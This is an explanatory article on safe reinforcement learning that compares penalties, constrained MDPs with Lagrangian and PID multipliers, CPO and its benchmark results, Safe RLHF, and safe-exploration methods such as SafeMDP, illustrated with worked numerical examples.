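# Safe reinforcement learning: shields, constrained exploration and reachability methods compared with learned danger functions

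## Reinforcement learning and what it means for an agent to be safe

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Researchers have applied the method to games, robots, data-centre cooling and the fine-tuning of language models. Outside games, some errors break the machine or injure somebody. Safe reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn to do a task well while keeping such failures rare or ruling them out.

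### How an agent learns from reward

Reinforcement learning problems are usually modeled as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $P(s' \mid s,a)$ that gives the probability of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $r(s,a)$, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. For a delivery robot, the state might hold its position, speed and battery charge, and an action might be a steering command. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end.

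The agent's behaviour is its policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of choosing each action in each state. A good policy earns a high return, which is the discounted sum of rewards from time $t$ onwards:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) interprets the discount factor $\gamma$ as assuming that the interaction ends with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step. With steps of 0.1 seconds, $\gamma = 0.95$ corresponds to a horizon of about two seconds. At those settings, a crash ten seconds away counts for $0.95^{100}$, or roughly 0.6 per cent, of its full weight.

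Two functions predict the return. The value function $V_\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$. The Q-function $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards. For the best possible policy, the Q-function satisfies the Bellman equation,

$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\Big],$$

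so the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in whatever state comes next. An agent that does not know $P$ can still learn $Q^*$ from experience. In Q-learning it corrects its estimate after every step by a fraction $\eta$ of the error:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big].$$

An agent that always takes the action with the highest current estimate may never discover a better one, so it has to explore. Under the common ε-greedy rule, it takes the action with the highest estimate with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and a random action with probability $\varepsilon$. Every action, however destructive, has a probability of at least $\varepsilon/|A|$ on each visit to a state. With four actions and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this minimum is 2.5 per cent, and over a hundred visits the agent has a 92 per cent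 chance of trying even the worst action at least once.

If there are few states, the agent can keep $Q$ in a table. Camera images take far too many possible values for that, so deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, a function with adjustable parameters that the agent fits to its experience. The network generalises, so experience at one street corner changes the estimates for similar corners that the agent has never visited. It can also generalise wrongly, and it has fewer theoretical guarantees than a table. Q-learning may diverge once an approximation replaces the table, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) lists the assumption that convergence for tables carries over to neural networks as one of the field's practical pitfalls.

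### Safe exploration and the trouble with penalties

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, named safe exploration as one of five practical research problems in preventing accidents. In their example, an office cleaning robot should experiment with mopping strategies but should not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. A robot that explores by acting at random makes no attempt to avoid the outlet, and they suspected that more sophisticated exploration, in which the agent follows one coherent plan for a long time, could do even more harm. Engineers often hard-code protection against known dangers. For example, a learning helicopter can have a fixed routine that overrides its policy and gains altitude whenever it is too close to the ground. This works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know what they are, which is less plausible for an agent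 that runs a power grid.

A year later Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, turned the problem into a small test. A robot has to cross an island to a goal without touching the water, which breaks the robot and ends the episode. At every step it receives its distance from the nearest water cell. Two deep reinforcement learning agents, A2C and Rainbow, trained for a million steps each. Both learned the task, but each stepped into the water more than 100 times because neither had a way to use the distance signal.

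Q-learning changes an estimate only after the agent has received the reward in question, so the obvious remedy, a large negative reward for failure, has no effect until the agent has failed. A larger penalty changes the estimate more, but no sooner.

A penalty also sets a price. Write $p(\pi)$ for the probability that an episode under policy $\pi$ contains a failure, and $\lambda$ for the penalty. Leaving discounting aside, and supposing that a failure ends the episode, the agent maximises

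$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[G_0] - \lambda\, p(\pi).$$

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) points out more generally that when reward and cost share a discount factor, the value of reward plus weighted cost equals the value of the reward plus the weighted value of the cost. The weight is therefore an exchange rate between reward and cost. A designer who sets $\lambda = 1000$ accepts one extra failure per thousand episodes for each additional unit of return, probably without thinking of it that way. If $\lambda$ is too small, the agent accepts more failures to earn more reward. If it is very large and every way of doing the task carries some risk, the best policy may be to do nothing. A tolerated failure probability alone does not determine the right $\lambda$, which also depends on the returns that the available policies earn, and nobody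 knows those before training.

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) describes further pitfalls. A hand-written reward may omit a detail and leave a loophole. A policy trained on a correct reward can still misbehave in states unlike those it was trained on, and an agent may learn to act safely while ignoring the task.

### Failure states and dangerous states

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary queue, on a single lane between barriers, and its brakes can slow it by 8 metres per second every second. It needs 25 metres to stop. The collision is a *failure state*, a state that the agent must never enter. When the car is 20 metres from the queue, no action can prevent the crash. The car is then in a *dangerous state*, in which the agent has not yet failed but can no longer guarantee that it will avoid failure. At 40 metres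 the car is in neither state, because it can still stop in time.

With $F$ for the set of failure states, a state $s$ outside $F$ is dangerous if

$$\Pr\nolimits_\pi\big(s_t \in F \text{ for some } t \mid s_0 = s\big) > 0 \quad \text{for every policy } \pi.$$

Krasowski and colleagues build the same distinction into their definition of provable safety. A state qualifies only if it meets the specification now and offers at least one action that a checking procedure can verify. A verified action leads only to other states that qualify, so by induction an agent that starts in such a state can avoid failure until the end of the episode.

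Dangerous states make penalties slower to learn from. The Q-learning update uses the value of the best action in the next state, so a penalty lowers the estimates for earlier states only once every action in the next state has a low estimate. If a dangerous state has four actions that all lead straight to failure, and all estimates start at zero, the agent has to fail four times, once with each action, before the maximum drops and the estimate for the action leading into that state can begin to fall.

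### Four questions inside the word "safe"

**In training, or only in deployment?** Let training produce a sequence of policies $\pi_0, \pi_1, \dots, \pi_K$, of which the last goes into service. Safety in deployment requires $p(\pi_K) \le \delta$ for some tolerated probability $\delta$. Safety in training requires

$$p(\pi_k) \le \delta \quad \text{for every } k = 0, \dots, K.$$

The weaker requirement is reasonable when all the learning happens in a simulator, where a crash does no harm. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) prove a guarantee of the stronger type. If the initial policy is safe, then with high probability every later policy exceeds the limit by at most a small margin. The confidence falls in proportion to the number of updates. They tried the method on a humanoid robot and a small drone, although their practical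 version does not meet all the assumptions of the proof. Requiring zero failures during learning is much stricter, since policies that always stayed within a limit of $\delta = 0.1$ could still fail a thousand times on average in ten thousand training episodes.

**On average, with high probability, or in the worst case?** Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, distinguish three levels of guarantee. Let the cost $c(s,a)$ be 1 in a failure state and 0 elsewhere. At the soft level, the method only encourages safety, through a penalty or through a limit on the expected total:

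$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d.$$

At the probabilistic level, the constraint holds with a stated probability, and at the hard level it holds always:

$$\Pr\nolimits_\pi\big(c(s_t,a_t) = 0\big) \ge q \quad \text{for all } t \qquad \text{(probabilistic)},$$

$$c(s_t,a_t) = 0 \quad \text{for all } t \text{ and all disturbances that the model allows} \qquad \text{(hard)}.$$

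An average can hide how the harm is distributed. An agent that takes one unsafe step in 10 per cent of episodes has the same expected total, 0.1 unsafe steps per episode, as an agent that takes ten unsafe steps in 1 per cent of them.

The right level depends on the application. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends hard constraints where a single violation is catastrophic, as with collisions or voltage limits in a power system. It recommends soft constraints for exploration in simulation and for violations from which the system can recover, such as slightly exceeding a speed limit. Hard constraints require accurate models and some tolerance for cautious behavior, and they may not be achievable. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) aims for safety with high probability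 rather than certainty because the sensors are noisy, outside forces disturb the system, and the dynamics model, learned from data, is uncertain.

**At each step, or over a whole episode?** The two limits

$$\Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_t \in F) \le \delta \ \text{ for every } t \le T \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_t \in F \text{ for some } t \le T) \le \delta$$

look alike and differ a great deal. If each step carries an independent failure probability of 0.001, an episode of 1,000 steps fails with probability 0.63. Adding up the steps gives an upper bound on the risk of the whole episode:

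$$\Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_t \in F \text{ for some } t \le T) \le \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \mathbb{1}(s_t \in F)\Big].$$

Mestres and colleagues use this inequality to show that a suitable limit on expected cumulative cost implies the limit on the episode-level probability of failure, but the converse does not hold. A robot that enters a forbidden zone in 5 per cent of episodes and stays for ten steps has a failure probability of 0.05 per episode but an expected count of 0.5 unsafe steps. If the first failure ends the episode, the two numbers are equal. Discounting also loosens the guarantee: for an episode of 101 steps and $\gamma = 0.99$, their formula turns a target of 0.10 into about 0.17.

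A sufficiently strict limit on every step does take care of the total. *MDPO* (2026), a training method with several simultaneous constraints, relies on the fact that a per-step limit of at most $(1-\gamma)$ times the cumulative budget keeps the discounted sum within that budget. At $\gamma = 0.99$ this means one per cent of the budget per step. The strictest per-step rule applies to actions. *Guardian* (2025) assumes an external test $g(s,a)$ and permits only the actions in

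$$A_{\text{safe}}(s) = \{a \in A : g(s,a) = 1\}.$$

The car's safety then depends on $g$. A test that forbids only immediate collisions would let the car drive on until it was 20 metres from the queue.

Some safety requirements apply to a sequence of states rather than to a single state. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) gives the example of a vehicle whose average speed over some period must stay below a limit, and labels whole trajectories as safe or unsafe. The alternative is to add the relevant history to the state, in this case a running average.

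**Relative to which model?** Every probability so far presupposes some description of the environment. If $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of environments that the designer considers possible, a robust guarantee has the form

$$\Pr\nolimits_{\pi,M}(s_t \in F \text{ for some } t \le T) \le \delta \quad \text{for every } M \in \mathcal{M},$$

and it covers the real world only if the real world belongs to $\mathcal{M}$. Brunke and colleagues stress that guarantees can come only from the assumptions in the formal problem. They split the dynamics into a known part and an unknown part, and classical robust control then protects against every unknown part within a fixed bound. The model need not be detailed. For Krasowski and colleagues a crude abstraction is good enough, provided that it covers everything safety-relevant that the real system can do. They also note that designers often weaken the specification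 itself, so that an unavoidable crash caused by another driver does not count against the agent.

Leike and colleagues show that a small change in the environment can take an agent outside the model it was trained on. Their agents learned to cross a lake of lava by a bridge, which the researchers then moved by one cell for the test. Reaching the goal earned 50 points, minus one for each step. In the test, the agents averaged −72.5 and −78.5, and some ran straight at the lava.

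### A robot with two routes

A small example lets us compare methods on the same numbers. A delivery robot chooses between a short route and a long one at the start of each trip. The short route has an expected return of 10 and a failure probability of 0.2, while the long route has an expected return of 6 and a failure probability of 0. A failure ends the trip. The operator tolerates a failure probability of up to 0.1.

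| Route | Expected return | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 | 0.2 |
| Long | 6 | 0 |

The tolerance of 0.1 is ambiguous. The operator may mean an average over many trips or a limit on each trip, and may or may not count the trips the robot makes while learning. The robot also starts without the figure of 0.2. If its own trips are its only source of information, it will fail on about one in five attempts at the short route while it estimates that figure.

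### Learned danger functions and their baselines

A learned danger function is an estimate of future failure that the agent fits to data. It takes a state, or a state and an action, and returns a number such as

$$D(s,a) \approx \Pr(\text{failure later} \mid s, a).$$

The agent can subtract the danger function's estimate from its reward, as in the fear model that Lipton and colleagues proposed in 2016, or reject any action whose estimate is too high. The function needs no model of the environment, only examples of what went wrong and what did not, so it can in principle work from camera images, where nobody can write down the dynamics.

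The older methods start from explicit assumptions. Some cap the expected cost of a policy. Others explore outwards from states that the designer knows to be safe, block actions with a shield computed from a model, or compute the set of states from which the agent can always avoid failure. Where the assumptions hold, shields and reachable sets can give hard guarantees, and in the benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues every provably safe method remained safe. A danger function fitted to finite data has no such guarantee by default. To be worth using, it has to be measurably better than the older methods in at least one way, such as blocking safe behaviour less often, needing fewer failures to learn from, handling problems too large or too poorly understood to model, or doing less damage when its estimates are wrong.

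## Limits on expected cost

Choosing a penalty for failure means guessing an exchange rate between failures and reward. Many designers would find it easier to state how much failure they can tolerate, and a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) lets them do so. After each action the agent receives a cost $c(s,a)$ as well as a reward, and it has to solve

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d,$$

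where $J(\pi)$ is the expected return, $J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\big]$ is the expected total cost, and $d$ is the budget. A problem can have several costs, each with its own budget. The standard reference is Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, point out that linear programming finds an optimal policy if the problem is finite and the model is known. A robot that learns from sensor readings usually meets neither condition.

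### From a budget to a price

The most common training method turns the budget back into a penalty, but lets the algorithm adjust the size of the penalty as it goes. It starts from the Lagrangian, which is the return minus a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ times the excess cost:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big).$$

Suppose an opponent picks $\lambda$ to make $\mathcal{L}$ as small as possible. If a policy exceeds the budget, the opponent can raise $\lambda$ without limit and drive $\mathcal{L}$ to minus infinity. If the policy is within the budget, the opponent can do no better than $\lambda = 0$, which leaves $J(\pi)$. The policy with the highest worst-case $\mathcal{L}$ is therefore the best policy within the budget.

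In practice the algorithm alternates. It improves the policy a little on reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, measures the cost of the new policy, and updates the multiplier with a step size $K_I$:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + K_I\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\big).$$

The multiplier rises when the agent exceeds the budget and falls when the agent is under it. Bista describes the multiplier as a learned penalty for violating the constraint.

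The delivery robot shows what this does. Let $q$ be the share of trips on the short route, and let each failure cost 1. The return is $10q + 6(1-q) = 6 + 4q$ and the expected cost is $0.2q$. A budget of 0.1 caps $q$ at one half, so the best policy tosses a fair coin before each trip, for a return of 8 and a cost of exactly 0.1. The Lagrangian is

$$\mathcal{L}(q,\lambda) = 6 + 0.1\lambda + (4 - 0.2\lambda)\,q.$$

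The robot does best to take the short route every time if $\lambda$ is below 20, and never to take it if $\lambda$ is above 20. At exactly 20, every mixture of the routes scores 8, so even the correct $\lambda$ gives the robot no reason to prefer the fair coin.

A policy that learns gradually will swing. If $q$ climbs the slope of the Lagrangian while $\lambda$ follows its own update, then in continuous time, and ignoring the limits on $q$ and $\lambda$,

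$$\dot q = 4 - 0.2\lambda, \qquad \dot\lambda = K_I\,(0.2q - 0.1), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \ddot q = -0.04\,K_I\,(q - 0.5).$$

This is the equation of a pendulum without friction. The share of short trips averages one half over the long run but never settles there, so the deployed policy depends on when training stops.

Even the optimum may not be what the operator intended. Half of the trips carry a failure risk of 20 per cent, twice the tolerated figure, and the other half carry none. In a thousand trips the robot should expect about 100 failures, all on the short route, and this is still within its budget. If the operator meant the limit to hold for each trip, the robot has to take the long route every time and accept a return of 6. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, mentions stricter variants of the CMDP that limit the probability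 of a high total cost, the average cost of the worst fraction of episodes, or the expected cost in each state separately. Most experiments nevertheless use the plain average.

### Damping the multiplier

*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) explained the swings in terms of control engineering. The ordinary multiplier is a running sum of past excesses, or integral control. It keeps rising while the cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as the cost returns to the limit and then pushes the cost too far below it. Existing convergence proofs also require the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy, which leaves time for many violations before the multiplier takes full effect.

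Their remedy was the PID controller, the standard device of industrial control, which adds a proportional and a derivative term:

$$\lambda = \max\big(0,\ K_P\,\Delta + K_I\,I + K_D\,\partial\big).$$

Here $\Delta = J_C - d$ is the current excess, $I$ is the running sum, and $\partial$ is the latest increase in cost, or zero if the cost fell. For the delivery robot, the proportional term adds $-0.04\,K_P\,\dot q$ to the pendulum equation. This term acts as friction, so the oscillations die out and the policy settles at choosing each option with probability 1/2. The derivative term raises the Lagrange multiplier while the cost is still rising towards the limit.

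On simulated robots, proportional control removed most of the oscillation and gave higher returns for the same amount of constraint violation. A much larger $K_I$ also stopped the oscillation, but it made the multiplier jump between extremes and lowered the return. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) updates the multiplier with a controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them. The classic and PID rules are special cases of this method. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a network to supply multipliers for constraints on individual states and includes a proof of convergence.

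### Constrained Policy Optimization

A Lagrangian method can exceed the cost limit while its multiplier is too low. Achiam and colleagues designed Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) to keep every intermediate policy close to satisfying the limit. Each update changes the policy network's parameters from $\theta_k$ to $\theta_k + x$ as follows.

1. Run the current policy $\pi_k$ for some episodes. Estimate its excess cost $e = J_C(\pi_k) - d$, and the gradients $g$ and $b$ of the return and the cost with respect to the parameters.
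2. Consider only new policies inside a *trust region*, meaning that their action probabilities differ from those of $\pi_k$ by at most $\delta$ on average. The measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Episodes from the old policy are a poor guide to a policy that behaves very differently.
3. Inside that region, treat return and cost as straight lines and solve
$$\max_x\ g^\top x \quad\text{subject to}\quad e + b^\top x \le 0, \qquad \tfrac12\,x^\top H x \le \delta,$$
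where $H$ describes the curvature of the divergence. The solution involves a multiplier, but CPO computes it afresh at every update, so there is no running sum to overshoot.
4. Shorten the step until the sampled estimates satisfy both constraints.
5. If no step in the trust region satisfies the linearised budget, ignore the reward and take a *recovery step* that only reduces cost:
$$x = -\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^\top H^{-1} b}}\;H^{-1} b.$$

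Achiam and colleagues proved a bound on how far an update can overshoot the budget. If the algorithm solves the trust-region problem exactly, before the simplification to straight lines, then

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\;\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon_C$ is the largest change in expected future cost, over all states, from letting the new policy choose one action before returning to the old one. With $\delta = 0.01$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon_C = 0.1$, the permitted overshoot is 140. If the agent can incur a cost of at most 1 per step, its discounted total cannot exceed 100 whatever it does, so at these settings the bound rules nothing out. A version of the update with a stronger guarantee exists, but its steps are too small to be practical.

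CPO, as implemented, also departs from the assumptions of the proof. It estimates the gradients from samples, uses linear approximations, and inverts $H$ only approximately. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020), which introduced a simpler competitor called FOCOPS, notes that because of these errors CPO needs extra updates to recover from violations, and that the recovery may not work well.

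CPO did well in its original experiments, where simulated robots had to run in a circle without leaving a safe zone, or collect apples without touching bombs. It held the cost near the limit throughout training, while a Lagrangian method often over- or under-corrected. Fixed penalties did worse still. For a four-legged robot on the circle task, a penalty of 1 led to very high costs, and with a penalty of 5 the policy never learned to earn any reward. In most of these experiments, CPO also used a learned danger function, a separate model that predicted the probability of entering an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps. The researchers added this prediction to the cost as a safety margin. CPO came close to satisfying the constraint without the margin, but the margin removed most of the remaining error.

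### The benchmarks

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gave researchers a common set of tasks. Three simulated robots (a point, a car and a four-legged "Doggo") must reach goals, press buttons or push a box in an arena with hazards, fragile vases, pillars and moving obstacles. The three robots, three tasks and two levels of difficulty make 18 constrained environments, and the layout changes at the start of every episode. Each time step with any unsafe contact adds 1 to the cost. Ray and colleagues set the limit at 25 per episode of 1,000 steps, which allows unsafe contact in 2.5 per cent of steps.

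The table compares CPO with Lagrangian versions of TRPO and PPO, two standard algorithms that change a policy in small steps. The results are averages over all 18 environments, given as percentages of the figures for unconstrained PPO. "Violation" is the amount by which the final policy exceeds the budget.

| Method | Return | Violation | Cost rate over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 78.4% | 59.3% | 64.6% |
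| TRPO-Lagrangian | 33.1% | 1.8% | 26.5% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 24% | 2.6% | 24.5% |

The Lagrangian methods roughly kept to the cost limit, while CPO failed to meet it in nearly every environment, reversing the earlier result. Ray and colleagues attributed CPO's failures to approximation errors on harder tasks. They had also left out the learned failure predictor, which may account for part of the difference. The Lagrangian methods gave up a lot of reward. On Doggo, the Lagrangian version of PPO averaged a return of zero, although unconstrained PPO had learned to walk.

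*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt and extended the suite and ran 16 algorithms on 54 environments. When the only constraint was a speed limit, PPO-Lagrangian cut the cost by 98 per cent and the reward by 45 per cent. Navigation among randomly placed obstacles was much harder. By the published figures, PPO-Lagrangian ended within the cost limit on 14 of 20 navigation tasks and CPO on 8. During training, CPO's cost stayed closer to the limit, while PPO-Lagrangian's was more often far above or far below it. PID control reduced the time spent far above the limit.

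Newer experiments are larger, and their results are less favourable to every method. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) moved the simulation onto graphics processors and trained seven methods on eight tasks at three difficulty levels, with 500 million steps per run and ten runs per setting. PPO-Lagrangian stayed within the budget in 96 per cent of the 24 combinations of task and difficulty, but earned the highest reward of any safe method in only two. FOCOPS was safe in 83 per cent and best in six. P3O, which increases a penalty while the agent is over budget, was safe in 71 per cent and best in eight. Subtracting the cost from the reward worked on most of the easiest tasks but only a quarter of the hardest.

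The rankings are fragile, however. Changing one general PPO setting raised the reward of three methods on a pushing task from about 30 to about 81, which put them ahead of FOCOPS. No method, including unconstrained PPO, learned anything useful on five of the eight tasks when the input was camera images.

*SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) addressed a different cause of the swings. Once the policy is safe, the multiplier falls, and the reward pulls the policy back across the boundary. The method uses a learned danger function called a cost critic, a network that estimates the future cost of an action. At each policy update, the algorithm tries a few dozen small random changes to the proposed action. If one has a lower predicted violation, the algorithm pulls the policy towards it. A second multiplier sets the strength of this pull and, unlike the ordinary multiplier, does not fall when the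 policy becomes safe. The search happens only during these updates, so the agent still executes its own unmodified actions.

Liu and colleagues tested two versions on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, and both kept the average cost below the budget of 25 on every task. The ordinary Lagrangian versions of the same algorithms exceeded the budget on four and three tasks respectively, and the PID versions on three and two. CPO exceeded it on six, although it was still improving when training stopped. On a two-legged walking task, the version built on the SAC algorithm raised the reward from 921 to 2,831 and cut the average cost from 27 to 1.5.

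Some episodes were much worse than these averages. On one navigation task, the same version had a mean cost of 12.6 with a standard deviation of 16.7. Because costs cannot be negative, a spread that wide means some episodes had costs above 25.

### Safe RLHF

Ray and colleagues suggested that an agent could learn its cost function from human judgements, just as it can learn a reward function. Dai, Pan and colleagues applied this idea to language models in *Safe RLHF* (2023). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using a reward model learned from people's preferences between answers. In Safe RLHF, annotators compare answers separately for helpfulness and for harmlessness. The helpfulness comparisons produce a reward model, the harmlessness comparisons produce a cost model, and a Lagrange multiplier balances the two during training. The budget therefore limits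 only harm that the cost model detects. It also applies to the average cost, so needlessly cautious answers to some prompts can offset harmful answers to others. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) called this effect safety compensation and proposed constraining the cost for every prompt instead of the average.

### Failures during training

The main objection to all these methods is that the agent learns what is unsafe by doing it. Ray and colleagues concede that algorithms with no model and no memory of old experience must keep having unsafe encounters to learn from them. A Safety Gym robot that kept exactly to its budget through the standard ten million training steps would still spend 250,000 of them in unsafe contact. Published comparisons often omit unsafe contact during training. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) observes that many benchmarks report only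 the return and cost of the final policy. Ray and colleagues recommended reporting the cost rate over all of training for this reason.

The objection has less force in a simulator, but even there the budget guarantees nothing about any single episode.

In return, the designer needs only a signal that reports each cost as it occurs, not a model of the environment or a set of states known to be safe. Lagrangian methods can therefore be used on a 12-jointed robot or a language model, and later work such as Recovery RL, which uses a learned danger function, takes them as baselines. They also suit costs that are cumulative, such as wear and tear on a robot's parts, an example from Stooke and colleagues. No single step wears out a joint, so the owner wants to limit the total wear, and a rule that forbids individual actions is poorly suited to that.

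## Exploring outwards from a known safe set

Another family of methods tries to prevent even the first failure, rather than only limit the expected harm from failures. The agent starts in a few states that its designer knows to be safe and takes measurements there. It enters a new state only when the data so far show that the state is safe and that the agent can get back.

### The way back

Most theory of exploration assumes that the environment is *ergodic*, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is final. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) pointed out that physical systems rarely satisfy this assumption. For example, a helicopter cannot recover from a crash by itself. They proposed that the agent should explore only with policies that keep it able to return to its starting state.

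Suppose the agent leaves its home state $s_0$ under an exploration policy $\pi_o$, and an operator recalls it at a random time $T$, when it is in state $S_T$. The exploration policy meets the requirement at safety level $q$ if there is a return policy $\pi_r$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{P\sim\beta}\Big[\Pr\nolimits_P\big(\pi_r \text{ leads from } S_T \text{ back to } s_0\big)\Big] \ge q.$$

Here $\beta$ is the agent's belief, a probability distribution over the transition functions $P$ that the environment might have. The same return policy must work for all of them. If the way back is up in half of the possible environments and left in the other half, every environment has a return route, but the agent does not know which one to take.

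A map of four cells, each numbered with its height, shows why avoiding failure is not enough. As in one of Moldovan and Abbeel's experiments, a rover can drop any distance but can climb only one level at a time. Suppose it moves in four directions and sees only the cells directly beside it.

| | West | East |
|---|---|---|
| **North** | 3 (home) | 1 |
| **South** | 3 | unknown, 1 to 5 |

No cell here is a failure state. If the rover drops into the north-east pit, it cannot climb the two levels back to home and has to go round through the south-east cell, which works only if that cell's unknown height is 2. At a height of 1, the next climb is too steep, and at 3 or more the rover cannot enter the cell. If the five heights are equally likely, the rover gets home with probability 0.2. Otherwise it stays in the pit permanently without violating a constraint. The pit is not a dangerous state either,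 because a rover that sits still in it never fails. If the rover were required to be able to return with probability at least 0.9, it would drive south first, look at the unknown cell, and enter the pit only if the height turned out to be 2.

Moldovan and Abbeel proved that deciding whether any policy meets the requirement is NP-hard in general. Their algorithm therefore enforces a stricter condition that it can compute. It first finds the best policy for returning, then the best exploration policy that meets the condition with that return policy. They tested it for 15,000 steps on a simulated 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The unconstrained explorer soon got stuck in a crater and reduced the terrain model's entropy, a measure of uncertainty, by 3,214. With a safety level of 0.98 the reduction was 7,680, and with 0.70 it was 35,975. The return requirement improved exploration here because a trapped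 rover cannot observe new terrain.

### SafeMDP

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, reduced the computation needed by treating the safety of a state separately from the route to it. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, assumes that the agent knows where each action leads but does not know the *safety feature* $r(s)$, a number that must stay at or above a threshold $h$ in every state the agent visits. For a rover, this number might describe how far the slope is below the steepest one it can climb.

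SafeMDP estimates the safety feature with a Gaussian process (GP), which fits a curve to measurements and gives an error bar at every point. The designer chooses a kernel, a formula for how closely the values at two states should agree given the distance between them. From the kernel and the measurements, the GP computes a mean $\mu(s)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(s)$ for each state, with $\sigma(s)$ growing as the state gets further from the measurements. The interval $\mu(s) \pm \sqrt{\beta}\,\sigma(s)$, where $\beta$ here sets the width, gives a lower bound $l_t(s)$ and an upper bound $u_t(s)$. The algorithm keeps the tightest bounds found so far.

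To extend these bounds to new states, it also needs a Lipschitz constant $L$, the most by which the safety feature can change per unit of distance. If $\hat S_{t-1}$ is the current safe set, the states that pass the safety test are

$$S_t = \{\, s : l_t(s') - L\,d(s,s') \ge h \ \text{ for some } s' \in \hat S_{t-1} \,\}.$$

The following example shows one expansion of the safe set in a corridor with cells A, B, C and D, one metre apart. Only A is in the initial safe set, $h = 0$, $L = 0.3$ per metre, and the error bars are two standard deviations.

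1. **Test for safety.** The rover measures at A. The GP gives a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.2, so the interval is 0.5 to 1.3. The value at B must be at least $0.5 - 0.3 = 0.2$, and B passes. For C the guarantee is only $0.5 - 0.6 = -0.1$, and C does not pass.
2. **Test the route.** A new state joins the safe set only if the rover can reach it in one step from the old set and can return through states that have passed the safety test. If the floor sloped so steeply that the rover could leave B only by way of C, it would have to stay out of B for now.
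3. **Choose a measurement.** The algorithm looks for *expanders*, safe states where a favourable reading could certify something new. It picks the expander with the widest interval and takes the shortest safe path there. Suppose this is B.
4. **Update.** The reading at B gives a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.1, hence a lower bound of 0.5. Now C passes with 0.2 to spare, while D, two metres from B, does not.

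The theorem for SafeMDP has two parts. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the agent never enters an unsafe state, and after finitely many measurements it has found everything that it can safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy. This requires very wide intervals, with

$$\beta_t = 2B + 300\, I_t \log^3(t/\delta),$$

where $B$ limits how rough the safety feature can be and $I_t$ is the most information that $t$ measurements can provide about it. For $t = 100$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $I_t = 1$, the interval extends more than 360 standard deviations each way. No rover would get far with that, and Turchetta and colleagues fixed $\beta$ at 2 in their experiments. They also used the GP's intervals directly for the safety test and kept the Lipschitz constant only for finding expanders.

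With these settings, the simulated Mars rover explored over 80 per cent of the safely reachable part of a 120 by 70 metre area without attempting an unsafe move. A version without the return test soon reached a state with no safe way out. A version without the safety test drove over the edge of a crater. Without expanders, the rover stayed safe but covered only a small part of the area in the same number of iterations.

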